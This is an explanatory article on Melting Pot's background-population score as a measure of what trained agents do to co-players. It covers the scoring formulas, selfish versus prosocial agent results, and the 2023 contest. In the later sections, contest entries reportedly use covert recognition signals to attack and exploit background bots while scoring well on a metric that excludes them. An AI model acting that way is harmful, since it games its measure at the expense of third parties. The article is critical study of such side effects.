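# Melting Pot's background-population scores as a measure of an agent's effect on co-players

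## How does Melting Pot score trained agents and the players they meet?

Melting Pot is a suite of computer games for testing how artificial agents behave among players they have never met. Researchers at DeepMind released it in 2021 and enlarged it in 2022. Each test mixes newly trained agents with a fixed set of other players in one game. The official score is the average reward that the newly trained agents earn. The other players' average reward is a secondary metric, which the designers proposed in 2021 as a possible sign of side effects, meaning what the trained agents do to others.

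### Agents, game worlds and tests

A reinforcement learning agent is a program that observes its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward in return. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for turning observations into actions, so that it collects more reward over time. When several agents share a game, each agent's reward depends partly on what the others do.

In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) built the suite on the fact that an agent that does well with one set of partners or opponents may fail with another. Creating a new test for a single agent takes about as much labour as creating a new computer game. With several players, it takes less labour, because changing the co-players in an existing game gives the agent a different task.

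A substrate is the game without its players, consisting of the map, the objects on it, the rules and the rewards. The 2021 suite had 21 substrates, for between two and sixteen players. One of them, Clean Up, has seven players, an orchard and a river. A player gets a reward of 1 for each apple it collects. Pollution builds up in the river at a constant rate and slows the growth of the apples, which stop growing above a certain level of pollution. Any player can clear away a little pollution, but only at close range, so it has to leave the orchard, and it earns nothing for cleaning. Everyone gains from a clean river, but in the short run each player earns more by leaving the cleaning to others. Players can also fire a beam that removes any player it hits for 50 steps. An episode, one play of the game from start to finish, lasts 1,000 steps.

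The agents aren't given these rules. They see a small window of coloured squares (nine rows ahead, one behind and five columns to each side) and have to learn the rest by playing.

The trained agents under test form the focal population. The other players, called bots, form the background population. Their designers also trained the bots with reinforcement learning, but finished them beforehand, and the focal agents never meet them in training. A scenario combines a substrate (the physical environment), a background population and a fixed number of places for each population. Developers may train their agents in the substrate for as long as they like, but not in the scenarios.

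Leibo and colleagues trained one agent for each place in a substrate, so seven for Clean Up, and trained each for a billion steps. At test time they filled each focal place with an independent random draw from this group. Independent draws penalise a group in which every agent has one fixed job. If, to use invented numbers, two of the seven agents always clean and five always eat, three draws will include no cleaner in (5/7)³, or about 36%, of episodes, and only the bots will be left to clean the river. A population does better if each agent can take up whatever job is vacant.

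A scenario is in resident mode when focal players outnumber bots and in visitor mode when bots outnumber focal players. Leibo and colleagues motivate the distinction with self-driving cars, which have to drive acceptably whether they are a small minority on the road or, if they sell well, most of the traffic. The manufacturer does not know in advance which will be the case.

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes an enlarged suite, and two of its Clean Up scenarios show how much the mode can matter. In the first, a visitor scenario, three focal players join four bots that spend much of their time cleaning and rarely eat. The visitors should eat, because the bots already look after the river and any time a visitor spends cleaning is wasted. In the second, a resident scenario, four focal players share the game with three bots that eat and never clean. The focal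 players have to do all the cleaning, preferably all at once, so that the apples grow faster than the three bots can eat them. A population that had only learned to eat would score well in the first scenario and very poorly in the second.

The 2021 suite also had a universalisation mode, in which copies of one focal agent filled every player slot, to test what would happen if everyone behaved like that agent. This mode has no background score because the game contains no bots.

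### Two averages over the same episodes

A player's return is the total reward it collects in an episode under the substrate's own rules. In Clean Up this is simply the number of apples it picked. The focal score is the mean return of the focal players in a scenario, and the background score is the mean return of the bots. (The papers call them focal per-capita return and background per-capita return.)

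To state this exactly, let a substrate $\mathcal{M}$ have $N$ players. A binary vector $\mathbf{c}=(c_1,\dots,c_N)$ records who is who: $c_i=1$ if place $i$ belongs to a focal player and $c_i=0$ if it belongs to a bot. The vector has $m$ ones and $n$ zeros, so $N=m+n$. For the Clean Up scenario with three visitors and four bots, $\mathbf{c}=(1,1,1,0,0,0,0)$, $m=3$ and $n=4$. Write $f$ for the focal population and $g$ for the background population, each of them a probability distribution over policies. In slightly condensed notation, the focal score that Leibo and colleagues define is

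$$\bar{R}(f\mid\mathcal{M},\mathbf{c},g)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{N}c_i\,V_i,\qquad V_i=\mathbb{E}\big[R_i(\boldsymbol{\pi}\mid\mathcal{M})\big],\qquad \pi_i\sim h_i=f^{\,c_i}\,g^{\,1-c_i}.$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the policy that plays in place $i$, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ is the whole line-up of $N$ policies, and $R_i$ is the expected return of player $i$ in that line-up. The distribution $h_i$ determines which population supplies the policy for place $i$. If $c_i=1$, the exponent on $g$ is zero and the policy comes from the focal population; if $c_i=0$, it comes from the background population. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ averages over all these independent draws, so $V_i$ is the expected return in place $i$ before the line-up is drawn. The factor $c_i$ removes the bots' returns from the sum, and dividing by $m$ gives the mean over the focal players.

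The bots therefore affect the focal score, but their own rewards don't count toward it. Leibo and colleagues write that, for the focal players, the $N$-player game reduces to an equivalent $m$-player game. The bots become part of the environment, like the river.

The background score uses the same draws and changes only which players count:

$$\bar{R}_{\mathrm{bg}}(f\mid\mathcal{M},\mathbf{c},g)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-c_i)\,V_i.$$

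The factor $1-c_i$ keeps exactly the players with $c_i=0$. This second formula follows from an appendix to the 2021 paper, which defines background per-capita return in words as the average return of players drawn from the background population. The paper does not print the formula itself.

The second formula counts only the bots' returns, but the score still depends on the focal population $f$. The bots' policies are fixed, so if an evaluator replaces one focal population with another and keeps the substrate, the background population and the places the same, any change in the bots' expected return comes from the new focal players. In Clean Up, focal players can affect that return by eating apples the bots could have eaten, by clearing pollution, which makes apples grow for everybody, or by hitting a bot with the beam, which removes it from the game for 50 steps. The score measures these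 effects only through apples, so a bot removed while the orchard is bare loses little or nothing.

Evaluators estimate the expectations by averaging over a number of episodes. The organisers of a public Melting Pot contest in 2023 ran 4 episodes per scenario while entrants were developing their agents and 80 for the final evaluation, to allow for variance, according to the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report*. The estimate of a background score is even less reliable when a scenario has few bots. Some resident scenarios in Clean Up have six focal players and one bot, so the "mean over the bots" is a single player's return.

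In an invented example, three focal players in Clean Up earn 60, 50 and 40, and four bots earn 12, 8, 10 and 10. The focal score is 150/3 = 50 and the background score is 40/4 = 10. A second focal population, in the same scenario with the same bots, gets a focal score of 35 and a background score of 20. The first population ranks higher on Melting Pot's official metric, although the bots earned twice as much with the second.

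We can't yet conclude that the first population harmed anyone, because that depends on the baseline we compare the 10 apples with. The altruistic bots in the visitor scenario above would have a low background score with almost any co-players, because they seldom stop cleaning to eat.

### Why the focal score is the official one

Leibo and colleagues chose the focal score as the primary metric because the benchmark's main purpose is to compare learning algorithms and expose problems that none of them has solved. They wanted a measure that is rigorous and easy to interpret. The focal score fits fairly directly, since it measures how well the agents produced by an algorithm perform alongside players that the algorithm could not train with.

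Agapiou and colleagues explain in the 2022 report that adding up all players' rewards does not work as a score across the whole suite, because some of the games are zero-sum. In these games one player's gain is always another's loss, so the total is zero whatever happens. In Arena Running with Scissors, for example, eight players gather rock, paper and scissors items and challenge one another, and the loser of an encounter loses exactly what the winner gains. The total could not rank an excellent population above a hopeless one, since both would score 0.

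The background score has a related weakness in such games. Write $F$ for the focal score and $B$ for the background score. The total return is $mF+nB$, and setting it to zero gives

$$B=-\frac{m}{n}F.$$

In purely competitive substrates, the background score is the focal score with its sign reversed and its scale changed, so it adds no information about side effects. Leibo and colleagues left these substrates out when they reported background scores.

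Outside zero-sum games, the quantities no longer determine one another, and the total can mislead in a different way, by hiding how the return is divided. In the invented Clean Up example, the total return is 3 × 50 + 4 × 10 = 190 with the first focal population and 3 × 35 + 4 × 20 = 185 with the second. The totals are almost the same, but the four bots together got 40 apples in the first case and 80 in the second.

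In a short passage on secondary metrics in their 2021 paper, Leibo and colleagues suggest looking at the bots' share to help judge whether trained agents are fit for a practical application, where a good rank among algorithms would not be enough. They reason that the focal agents did not train to serve the bots' interests, and that humans could be in the same position in a real deployment, so the impact on the bots "may be an indicator" of the impact on humans. The passage offers no evidence about people.

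Leibo and colleagues are concerned with what economists call negative externalities, costs that fall on third parties. A focal population might harm the broader population while sparing its own members. The focal score can't measure this harm because its formula excludes the players who suffer it. In Clean Up, focal players could get a high focal score and a low background score by taking apples as soon as they appear and leaving the cleaning to the bots. Leibo and colleagues relate the idea to research on value alignment and AI safety, where unintended side effects are an ongoing concern.

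A mean says nothing about how evenly the bots share a gain or a loss, so the same passage suggests measuring inequality among them too. In the appendix this becomes background positive-income equality. With $r_i^+$ for the return of bot $i$, or 0 if that return is negative, and $n$ for the number of bots, the definition is

$$Q=1-\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left|r_i^+-r_j^+\right|}{2n\sum_{i=1}^{n}r_i^+}.$$

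$Q$ is one minus the Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality. For the invented bots with 12, 8, 10 and 10 apples, the differences over all ordered pairs add up to 24 and the denominator is 2 × 4 × 40 = 320, so $Q$ is 0.925, close to perfect equality. If one bot had taken all 40 apples, the background score would still have been 10. Leibo and colleagues say $Q$ is 0 in that case, but their printed formula gives $1/n$, which is 0.25 for four bots and comes near 0 only in large groups. $Q$ therefore can't be expected to span the full range from 0 to 1 in games of this size.

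Agapiou and colleagues repeated the proposal almost word for word in 2022, for a suite that had grown to over 50 substrates and more than 250 scenarios, and they kept the focal score as the primary metric. The larger suite also allows players in the same game to have different roles, which slightly complicates the background score. In Allelopathic Harvest, a berry-growing game for sixteen players, eight by default get a reward of 2 for a red berry and 1 for any other, and the other eight get 2 for a green one. Two players can therefore eat the same number of berries from the same field and get different returns. A mean over bots with different roles depends on the mix of roles as well as on the agents the bots played with. Comparisons between focal populations within one scenario are unaffected, because the roles stay the same.

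### Normalised scores

Raw scores from different games are not comparable. A return of 10 may be poor in a game where food is plentiful and excellent in one where most encounters end in a loss. Leibo and colleagues therefore rescale the scores within each scenario by min-max normalisation. If $x$ is the raw score of one population, and $x_{\min}$ and $x_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest raw scores among the tested populations, the normalised score is

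$$\frac{x-x_{\min}}{x_{\max}-x_{\min}}.$$

The 2021 appendix rescales the background score in the same way as the focal score, so the worst population gets 0 and the best gets 1. In the invented example, suppose the background scores of all tested populations run from 5 to 25. The first population's 10 becomes (10 − 5)/(25 − 5) = 0.25, and the second population's 20 becomes (20 − 5)/(25 − 5) = 0.75.

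A normalised background score places the bots' earnings between the lowest and highest in the comparison. In this example, a score of 0 still means 5 apples per bot, and 0.75 means three quarters of the way from the lowest earnings to the highest, not three quarters of what the bots could have earned. The scores also depend on which populations are compared, so adding one beside which the bots earned 45 apples would lower the normalised scores for 10 and 20 apples to 0.125 and 0.375, even if the first two populations played exactly as before. Focal and background scores have separate ranges, so 0.5 on one scale does not represent the same number of apples as 0.5 on the other.

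Leibo and colleagues included two special agents among the tested populations, meant to set a rough floor and ceiling for the focal range. The floor agent picks its actions at random. The ceiling agent, which they call an exploiter, maximises its own return and, unlike ordinary focal agents, trains directly on the scenario in which it will play.

This often works, but Agapiou and colleagues list a number of exceptions. In the Clean Up scenario with three free-riding bots, the exploiter did no better than the random agent, and too low a ceiling makes the other populations look better than they are. In a game called Coins, the bottom of the range was too low. The random agent's score was so negative that every trained population seemed strong by comparison, even though none had learned to cooperate. In a Collaborative Cooking scenario, the random agent scored highest because it stayed out of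 the competent bots' way, while the trained agents interfered with them.

The ends of the range mean even less for the background score. An exploiter trains to increase its own return, and nothing in that training makes it benefit the bots. The top of the background range is the highest background score among the tested populations, and there is no reason to think it is close to the best that any agent could do for the bots.

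Fixing the ends of the range removes part of the difficulty, because newcomers cannot shift them. AIcrowd, which hosted the 2023 contest, set 0 and 1 in each scenario at the scores of the worst and best baseline populations from the 2022 report, and let entrants score below 0 or above 1. If 5 and 25 were the fixed ends in the invented example, a population that left the bots with 30 would get 1.25. The organisers first used the random agent's score as 0 and the exploiter's as 1. AIcrowd's *Evaluation Score Update* explains that they switched to the lowest and highest baselines because, in some scenarios, these were other agents. *Melting Pot Contest*, the report on the event by Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024), therefore treats a score above 1.0 as an improvement on the best baseline. The contest ranked entrants on focal scores alone.

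### What the evaluation software records

Anyone who wants background scores for new agents needs software that saves the bots' returns, but the public documentation barely covers this. In *Melting Pot Testing*, an October 2021 discussion on the project's GitHub page, the user LukasSchaefer (2021) asked for scripts to carry out the paper's protocol. A maintainer answered with the example of a scenario that tests 3 focal agents alongside 5 background agents. Each episode has 8 players, but the scenario's attribute for the number of players is 3. A script that used this attribute to choose whose rewards to add up would presumably compute the focal score and miss the bots. The maintainer's answer does not cover what the software stores.

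Agapiou and colleagues included standardised evaluation scripts in the 2022 release, expressly to make it easier for others to re-analyse published results. The description of the released package, Google DeepMind's *Melting Pot*, mentions an evaluation library for trained models and a notebook with the 2022 report's evaluation results. Neither this description nor the one in Google DeepMind's code repository specifies whether the library or the results include the bots' returns.

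The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* gives firmer evidence, though only about the contest's own evaluation. It plots mean focal returns and mean background returns for the top twelve teams on each of the four contest substrates. The organisers must therefore have recorded what the bots earned, so Melting Pot scenarios allow this. It remains unverified whether the released library does it by default and whether the result files from 2022 contain background returns.

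## What did selfish and prosocial agents do to background players' returns?

On average, background players earned more alongside prosocial agents, which had learned from a shared reward, than alongside selfish agents, which had learned from their own. Leibo and colleagues report this in an appendix to their 2021 paper, which gives background scores for the agents they had already ranked by focal score. The selfish agents mostly ranked higher by focal score.

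### Selfish and prosocial versions of three algorithms

The experiment used three learning algorithms. A3C, which was well established, trains a policy together with an estimate of future reward, and makes an action more likely when it turns out better than the estimate. V-MPO was newer and had state-of-the-art results on many single-agent benchmarks. It moves the policy in limited steps towards recent actions that did better than expected. OPRE was designed for multiplayer games. It chooses among 16 learned behaviours, and during training its estimate of future reward also uses what the other players can see. All three had visual and memory networks of the same size.

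Each algorithm came in two versions. In the selfish version, every agent learned from its own reward. In the prosocial version, the $N$ players in a training game pooled their rewards, and each learned from the average,

$$\tilde r_i=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}r_j,$$

where $r_j$ is the reward that player $j$ receives under the substrate's rules. In Clean Up, which has seven players, a prosocial agent therefore gets 1/7 for every apple, whoever picks it. Cleaning the river earns a selfish agent nothing directly, but it earns a prosocial agent a share of all the extra apples.

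Prosocial agents shared rewards only with the agents they trained with, and no agent was ever rewarded for what a bot earned. Leibo and colleagues find it unsurprising that prosocial agents benefited the bots, since these agents had trained to raise other players' rewards. But those players were all fellow trainees, so any benefit to the bots came from behaviour that the agents had learned with one another and carried over to games with the bots.

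Leibo and colleagues trained only one group per version of an algorithm in each substrate. A difference between a selfish and a prosocial group in a single substrate may therefore partly reflect chance variation between training runs.

### The scenarios left out

The background analysis covers fewer scenarios than the focal ranking. Leibo and colleagues omitted the four zero-sum substrates (two versions of Running with Scissors, Capture the Flag and King of the Hill) because the focal population's impact on the bots there "is negative by definition". More precisely, the bots' total return is the negative of the focal players' total, so the bots gain when the focal team loses. In one Capture the Flag scenario, teams of four selfish A3C agents averaged −12.8 against four bots, so the bots must have averaged +12.8. Prosocial training would also be pointless in these games, because the average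 reward is always zero.

They also omitted every resident-mode scenario, where focal players outnumber bots, to make sure each remaining scenario had a large enough sample of bots. Going by the paper's list, this removed 23 of the 62 scenarios that have bots and aren't zero-sum. Of the 39 that remained, 30 are in visitor mode and nine have equal numbers of focal players and bots.

The reason for the exclusion is fair for a measure of inequality, which means nothing when there is only one bot. For the mean return, running more episodes would have served much the same purpose. The exclusion also loses useful evidence, because it removes the cases in which a few bots face a majority of trained agents, where the trained agents probably have the most influence over each bot. In more than half of the remaining visitor scenarios, a single focal agent joins the bots. Most of these games have seven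 or eight bots, so even a large effect on one bot changes the mean only slightly.

Some of the excluded scenarios are also designed so that good focal play hurts the bots. In Territory: Open, players claim resources that give rewards over time, and a player hit by the beam is out for the rest of the episode. One scenario places a single land-grabbing bot among eight focal players. According to its description, they should hit the bot early so that it can't interfere with a fair division.

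The analysis has no result for Commons Harvest: Open because both of its scenarios with bots are in resident mode. In this game, sixteen players pick apples from patches that never recover once someone takes the last apple. In training, the selfish groups averaged about 16 apples per player and the prosocial groups between 51 and 66. Players that moved at random averaged 30. The selfish agents did worse than that because they had learned to strip the patches. A background score should detect this kind of harm to others.

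### Higher returns for the bots, with two exceptions

For each of the three algorithms, the average background score was higher with the prosocial version than with the selfish one. Because this compares two kinds of trained agent, it can't show that the selfish agents left background players worse off than they would have been without those agents. Leibo and colleagues published the background results only as charts of normalised returns, and their table of raw returns covers only focal players, so they give the direction of the effects but not their size in apples or points.

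The paper names two exceptions, Chemistry and Collaborative Cooking. In the two Chemistry substrates, players carry molecules and earn rewards when certain reactions occur. One substrate has two food-producing cycles that both use energy, and making new energy takes by-products from both. Each bot specialises in one cycle, so a useful partner has to keep the other going. Many of the prosocial agents had not learned to do this. In training, the selfish OPRE group averaged 237.9 and the prosocial one 5.1. For V-MPO, the figures were 185.6 and 73.7.

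Leibo and colleagues attribute the failure to the "lazy agent" problem, described in earlier research on cooperative learning. When every agent receives the average reward, an agent gets the same amount whether it or another agent did the work. If its partners start to succeed while it is idle, the reward may reinforce idleness. Even an agent that does something useful receives only a fraction of the benefit, mixed with the results of everyone else's actions, so it is hard for the agent to learn which of its own actions helped. A group can have a tolerable average even if some of its members contribute almost nothing.

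The universalisation test, in which copies of one agent fill every place, gives some support to laziness as the explanation. In the other Chemistry substrate, the prosocial V-MPO group averaged 84.4 in training but 3.1 in this test, while the selfish group went from 177.6 to 138.0. Laziness is not the only possible cause, because agents that have each learned a different job would also fail the test. In the two-cycle substrate, the selfish OPRE group also dropped sharply, from 237.9 to 1.5.

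The explanation is weaker for Collaborative Cooking. No trained group, selfish or prosocial, earned anything in training there, so poor training can't explain a difference between the two. The comparison is also odd because the bots' work apparently earns reward for every player. In the version with an impassable counter, a visitor that acted at random alongside three competent bots still earned 198.6, and it could hardly have cooked that much itself.

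If the game gives every player the same reward, selfish and prosocial training have the same objective, and the focal scores are also the background scores. On that assumption, background players scored slightly lower with prosocial A3C agents than with selfish ones (203.0 against 211.7), considerably higher with prosocial V-MPO agents (165.2 against 125.0), and within half a point of the same with either version of OPRE. That would be a mixed result rather than a failure of prosocial training.

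### What the same agents earned for themselves

Prosocial agents had lower focal scores than selfish ones overall, but the gap depends heavily on the game. The table gives raw focal returns from four scenarios of the kind that the background analysis includes, with the selfish version's return first in each cell.

| Scenario | A3C | V-MPO | OPRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, one visitor among seven cooperating bots | 30.9 / 5.7 | 21.3 / 6.0 | 28.2 / 5.5 |
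| Chicken, one visitor among seven peaceful bots | 70.2 / 26.4 | 76.7 / 33.7 | 72.4 / 21.2 |
| Pure Coordination, one visitor among seven bots that favour one resource | 2.7 / 0.8 | 1.8 / 1.1 | 1.1 / 0.8 |
| Clean Up, three visitors among four cleaning bots | 91.5 / 380.3 | 280.5 / 354.5 | 330.6 / 290.7 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma substrate, players collect items that stand for cooperating or defecting and then challenge one another. Two cooperators get 3 points each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. The player with the lower reward loses its items and drops out for 200 of the episode's 1,000 steps, while the winner keeps its items and can play on immediately. A selfish visitor can therefore exploit one bot after another. Each time, the bot loses the 3 points it would have had from a cooperator and misses a fifth of the episode. When two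 cooperators meet, they tie, and the one who was challenged drops out. A cooperative visitor therefore loses playing time too, which probably explains why its score is much further below a selfish visitor's than you would expect from payoffs of 3 and 4.

When a visitor scores poorly, the bots can lose too. In Pure Coordination, two players who meet receive the same reward, which depends on how well their choices match. The prosocial A3C visitor earned 1.9 points less than the selfish one, so its partners together also earned 1.9 points less from meeting it. That is an average loss of about 0.27 points for each of the seven bots, unless they made up for it by meeting one another.

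Clean Up is the clearest case in which prosocial training helped the agents themselves. All three selfish groups ended training with an average of 0 apples, while the prosocial versions of A3C, V-MPO and OPRE averaged 36.9, 188.6 and 72.8. Leibo and colleagues conclude that only prosocial agents learned to play this game significantly better than chance. But selfish OPRE agents earned more than prosocial ones in all three visitor scenarios, where the selfish agents could benefit from the bots' cleaning.

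Those three visitor scenarios are also the only ones from Clean Up in the background analysis. In one, the bots clean almost all the time, and in the other two they alternate between cleaning and eating every 250 steps. The analysis omits the scenario with three free-riding bots, which depend entirely on the focal players to clean the river, because it is in resident mode. In that scenario, the selfish groups averaged 0.0 apples and the prosocial groups between 3.5 and 28.4. Few apples grew around the selfish groups, so the bots presumably found little to eat either.

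### How evenly the bots shared the gain

Leibo and colleagues also reported background positive-income equality, the quantity $Q$ defined earlier as one minus the Gini coefficient.

Take four bots with returns of 10, 10, 10 and 10. All the differences are zero, so $Q$ is 1. If the returns are 25, 5, 5 and 5 instead, the mean is still 10, but the first bot now differs from each of the others by 20. Counting every pair in both directions gives 2 × 3 × 20 = 120, and

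$$Q=1-\frac{120}{2\times 4\times 40}=0.625.$$

The background score is the same in both cases, although three of the four bots have only half as much in the second.

The mismatch noted earlier, a minimum of $1/n$ instead of the stated 0, arises when one of $n$ bots earns $R$ and the rest earn nothing. The lucky bot differs by $R$ from each of the $n-1$ others, so the sum over both directions is $2(n-1)R$, and

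$$Q=1-\frac{2(n-1)R}{2nR}=\frac{1}{n}.$$

The lowest possible value is therefore 1/3 with three bots, as in Collaborative Cooking, and 1/12 with the twelve bots of the largest visitor scenarios. Multiplying the Gini coefficient by $n/(n-1)$ before subtracting it from 1 would make the minimum 0 in every game and change the 0.625 above to 0.5. The varying minimum doesn't distort comparisons between two focal populations that face the same number of bots in the same scenario, but it makes values from different games hard to compare.

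The formula counts negative returns as zero, so $Q$ is 0.5 both for returns of 20, 20, 0 and 0 and for returns of 20, 20, −30 and −30, even though the mean falls from 10 to −5. This can matter in Allelopathic Harvest, where a player loses 10 points if the beam hits it a second time within 50 steps. If no bot has a positive return, the formula divides zero by zero and $Q$ is undefined.

Prosocial agents usually did not reduce equality among the bots. Leibo and colleagues single out one exception, Chicken, in which the bots' mean return rose "vastly" with prosocial agents and equality fell "mildly". Players in this game collect items for playing hawk or dove. Two doves get 3 points each, two hawks get nothing, and when a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 5 and the dove gets 2. Leibo and colleagues suggest that prosocial agents gave the bots more cooperative players to partner with or exploit,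 but that not every bot could find one. Two of the four Chicken scenarios in the analysis have only one focal player for seven bots.

The mean return and equality, $Q$, can move in opposite directions. In an invented example, four bots always play hawk, and each meets four focal players. If each bot meets one dove and three hawks, they all earn 5, so the mean is 5 and $Q$ is 1. If the focal players become more peaceful, three bots might meet only doves and earn 20 each, while the fourth meets two doves and two hawks and earns 10. The mean then rises to 17.5 and $Q$ falls to about 0.89. Equality falls even though every bot earns more, including the lowest earner, whose return doubles.

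The bots' reactions may also explain part of the gain in Chicken. In one scenario, two visitors join six bots that play dove until somebody plays hawk against them, and then play hawk against everyone for the rest of the episode. A prosocial visitor that always plays dove doesn't trigger this switch, but a single aggressive visitor can make the bots play hawk against each other, which lowers their returns even in encounters without the visitor.

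### Whether later work repeated the analysis

Agapiou and colleagues trained selfish and prosocial agents again for the 2022 report, with three training runs per substrate instead of one. They did not publish values for the background score or equality among the bots.

The 2022 report's focal results are a reason for caution about the 2021 background charts. A3C, renamed ACB, moved from last place among the three algorithms to first, and the report's main hypothesis is that it gained from an added component that rescales rewards during learning. Prosocial agents still trailed overall, but they now did best in several substrates besides Clean Up, including versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In 2021, selfish agents had scored higher in five of the six Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios with bots. The scenarios also changed between the two releases, so the difference can't be attributed to training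 alone. Since the focal results shifted this much, the background results could have shifted too, but the 2022 report doesn't establish whether they did.

The 2023 contest didn't repeat the comparison either, because its background returns are for competing teams' entries, not matched selfish and prosocial versions of the same algorithm.

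## Did the agents that won the Melting Pot contest leave background players worse off?

Trivedi and colleagues, who include the contest's organisers, report that entries with high focal scores in the 2023 Melting Pot contest often left the bots with poor returns. The problem was worst among entries that followed hand-written rules. Like the 2021 results for selfish and prosocial agents, these results compare one focal population with another and include no baseline without a focal population.

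### A contest scored on focal returns alone

The contest score left out the background bots' returns, although the contest was meant to be about cooperation. The Cooperative AI Foundation, one of the organisers, defines cooperative intelligence in its announcement, *Cooperative AI Contest*, as an agent's ability to achieve its goals in ways that promote social welfare. Trivedi and colleagues use nearly the same definition, with social welfare as the expected total return $mF+nB$, where the $m$ focal players average $F$ and the $n$ bots average $B$. Under AIcrowd's rules, the contest score was the normalised focal score, averaged over the scenarios of each substrate and then over the substrates.

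The organisers relied on their choice of scenarios to make up for this. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, agents in the contest's games "must engage in cooperative behaviour" to earn a high return. Trivedi and colleagues say only that they restricted the contest to scenarios in which an agent can achieve its goals while promoting social welfare. An agent in such a scenario may still earn more by acting in ways that don't promote social welfare.

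Three of the contest's four substrates have already come up: Clean Up, Allelopathic Harvest and the eight-player Prisoner's Dilemma. The fourth, Territory: Rooms, works much like Territory: Open. Its nine players start in separate rooms and claim walls as resources. They can also break through walls or take them from one another.

Over 600 people in more than 100 teams took part, and 73 teams submitted agents during the development phase, when they could test them in 22 public scenarios. For the final, 23 teams each chose up to three submissions, and each team's best one counted. The organisers ran the submissions in 51 held-out scenarios. Entrants had not seen the code or bots for these, but had received scores from 12 of the scenarios in a ten-day practice round. Most submissions played 80 episodes per scenario in the final, but *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025)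 reports that eight weaker ones played only 20.

The scenarios included both resident and visitor mode. The contest report's definition of visitor mode mistakenly repeats the condition for resident mode. Agapiou and colleagues give the correct definition.

### The returns of the top twelve teams

Eight of the 23 finalists scored higher than the best population from the 2022 report. Trivedi and colleagues charted mean focal and background returns for the top twelve teams and found that teams with high focal returns "often do not perform well" on background returns. They thought the entrants had optimised for returns within their own group and failed to cooperate with the background players.

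They don't print the numbers behind the chart or calculate a correlation. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* has separate charts for the four substrates, again without the numbers, and presents them as further support for using more than one metric. It doesn't identify any game as better or worse for the bots. Tešić and colleagues published the data for their later analysis, but the scores they describe are focal scores. The published text therefore doesn't show how large any loss to the bots was.

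The comparison also leaves out the eleven weakest finalists, because the organisers chose the twelve teams by focal score. In Clean Up, a weak population may never learn to clean, which leaves few apples for the bots too. If some of the excluded teams failed to clean, focal and background returns could have been positively correlated across all 23 finalists, even if they weren't among the top twelve.

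The main chart also averages over games in which focal and background returns are related differently. In Territory: Rooms, a focal player that takes a wall from a bot raises its own return and lowers the bot's. In Clean Up, a focal player that cleans the river can raise both. An entry could hurt the bots badly in the first game and help them in the second, and its average would hide both effects. Trivedi and colleagues also don't explain how they put background returns from different games on a common scale, although they explain this for focal scores.

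The focal ranking looks reliable. The 95% confidence intervals of the top twelve teams barely overlapped, and the order stayed the same when the organisers dropped the best and worst quarter of the runs before averaging. They report no such check for the background returns.

The entrants were also competing for a $10,000 prize pool, and the bots' returns did not count toward the prizes. So the chart is evidence about what people build when a metric excludes the other players' returns. The same teams might well have submitted different agents if the contest had rewarded high background returns.

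The simplest explanation for the low background returns is that the contest score didn't include them. Trivedi and colleagues call the problem overfitting, which usually means doing well on familiar cases and badly on new ones, and they suspect that the final scenarios were too similar to the public ones. But eight teams beat the best earlier population in the held-out scenarios, so their methods did carry over to unfamiliar bots, and overfitting in the usual sense doesn't explain the low returns.

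### How entries recognised their own members

The winning entry, by a team called Marlshmallows, used hand-written rules for each of the four games and no learning. Under the contest rules, agents could communicate only through actions that other players could see. In Territory: Rooms, the winning agents signalled to each other by starting the episode with the same fixed routine of turning and firing the beam that claims walls. They treated any neighbour that didn't do the same as a bot. Agents that met later signalled with the same beam.

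After that, the agents treated bots and fellow members differently. They looked for walls that were unclaimed or claimed by bots, broke into other rooms to reach those walls, and tried to get bots within range of the beam that removes players. The entry's description mentions no attacks on fellow members.

A little arithmetic shows why this pays under the contest's score. Suppose that an attack gains the attacker $a$ points and costs its victim $b$. If the victim is a bot, the focal score rises by $a/m$, because the bot's loss doesn't count. If the victim is another focal player, the focal score changes by $(a-b)/m$. An agent that can't tell the groups apart and attacks at random will hit a fellow member with probability $(m-1)/(N-1)$, where $N$ is the number of players, so the expected change is

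$$\Delta F=\frac{1}{m}\left(a-\frac{m-1}{N-1}\,b\right).$$

In an invented case with nine players, the attacker gains $a=4$ points and the victim loses $b=6$. With eight focal players and one bot, a focal player who attacks at random changes the focal score by an average of (4 − 5.25)/8, or about −0.16, while one who recognises the bot and attacks it raises the score by 0.5. With three focal players and six bots, even a random attack raises the focal score by an average of (4 − 1.5)/3, or about 0.83, because most potential victims are bots. Every attack lowers social welfare, as the organisers define it, by 2 points.

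Recognition can help the bots as well as harm them. In Clean Up, the winning agents lined up along a wall at the start of the episode. After 35 steps, the two nearest the river became cleaners and the others went to pick apples. This solves the earlier problem of a random draw with no cleaner, and the bots also benefit from the less polluted river. But the two cleaners could also leave for the orchard once they had seen enough other players in the water, so the winning agents would do less of the work when playing with bots that clean.

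In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the winner's agents preferred the red items, which stand for defecting, and then challenged the nearest available player. These rules didn't depend on recognition. They are bad for cooperating bots, and they were apparently bad for the winning team too. When Trivedi and colleagues estimated the abilities of eight submissions, the overall winner came out worst in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In that game, at least, low returns for the bots probably didn't lead to a high focal score.

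Several other leading teams wanted to treat the groups differently, with mixed success. The team rookie combined a learned policy with preset strategies. In Territory: Rooms, its agents first coloured the middle of their four walls, watched for others that did the same, and then moved in on the remaining players. In Allelopathic Harvest, its agents were supposed to identify themselves by turning blue, an unpopular colour. But the team mixed up red and blue in its image processing, didn't find the mistake until the last day, and did poorly in that game.

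MeltingTeam, which used reinforcement learning, thought the ideal strategy in the Prisoner's Dilemma was to cooperate with its own agents and defect against background players. The two were hard to tell apart in the images, so the team rewarded its agents only for mutual cooperation. The background players may have benefited, since they met agents trained to cooperate with anyone.

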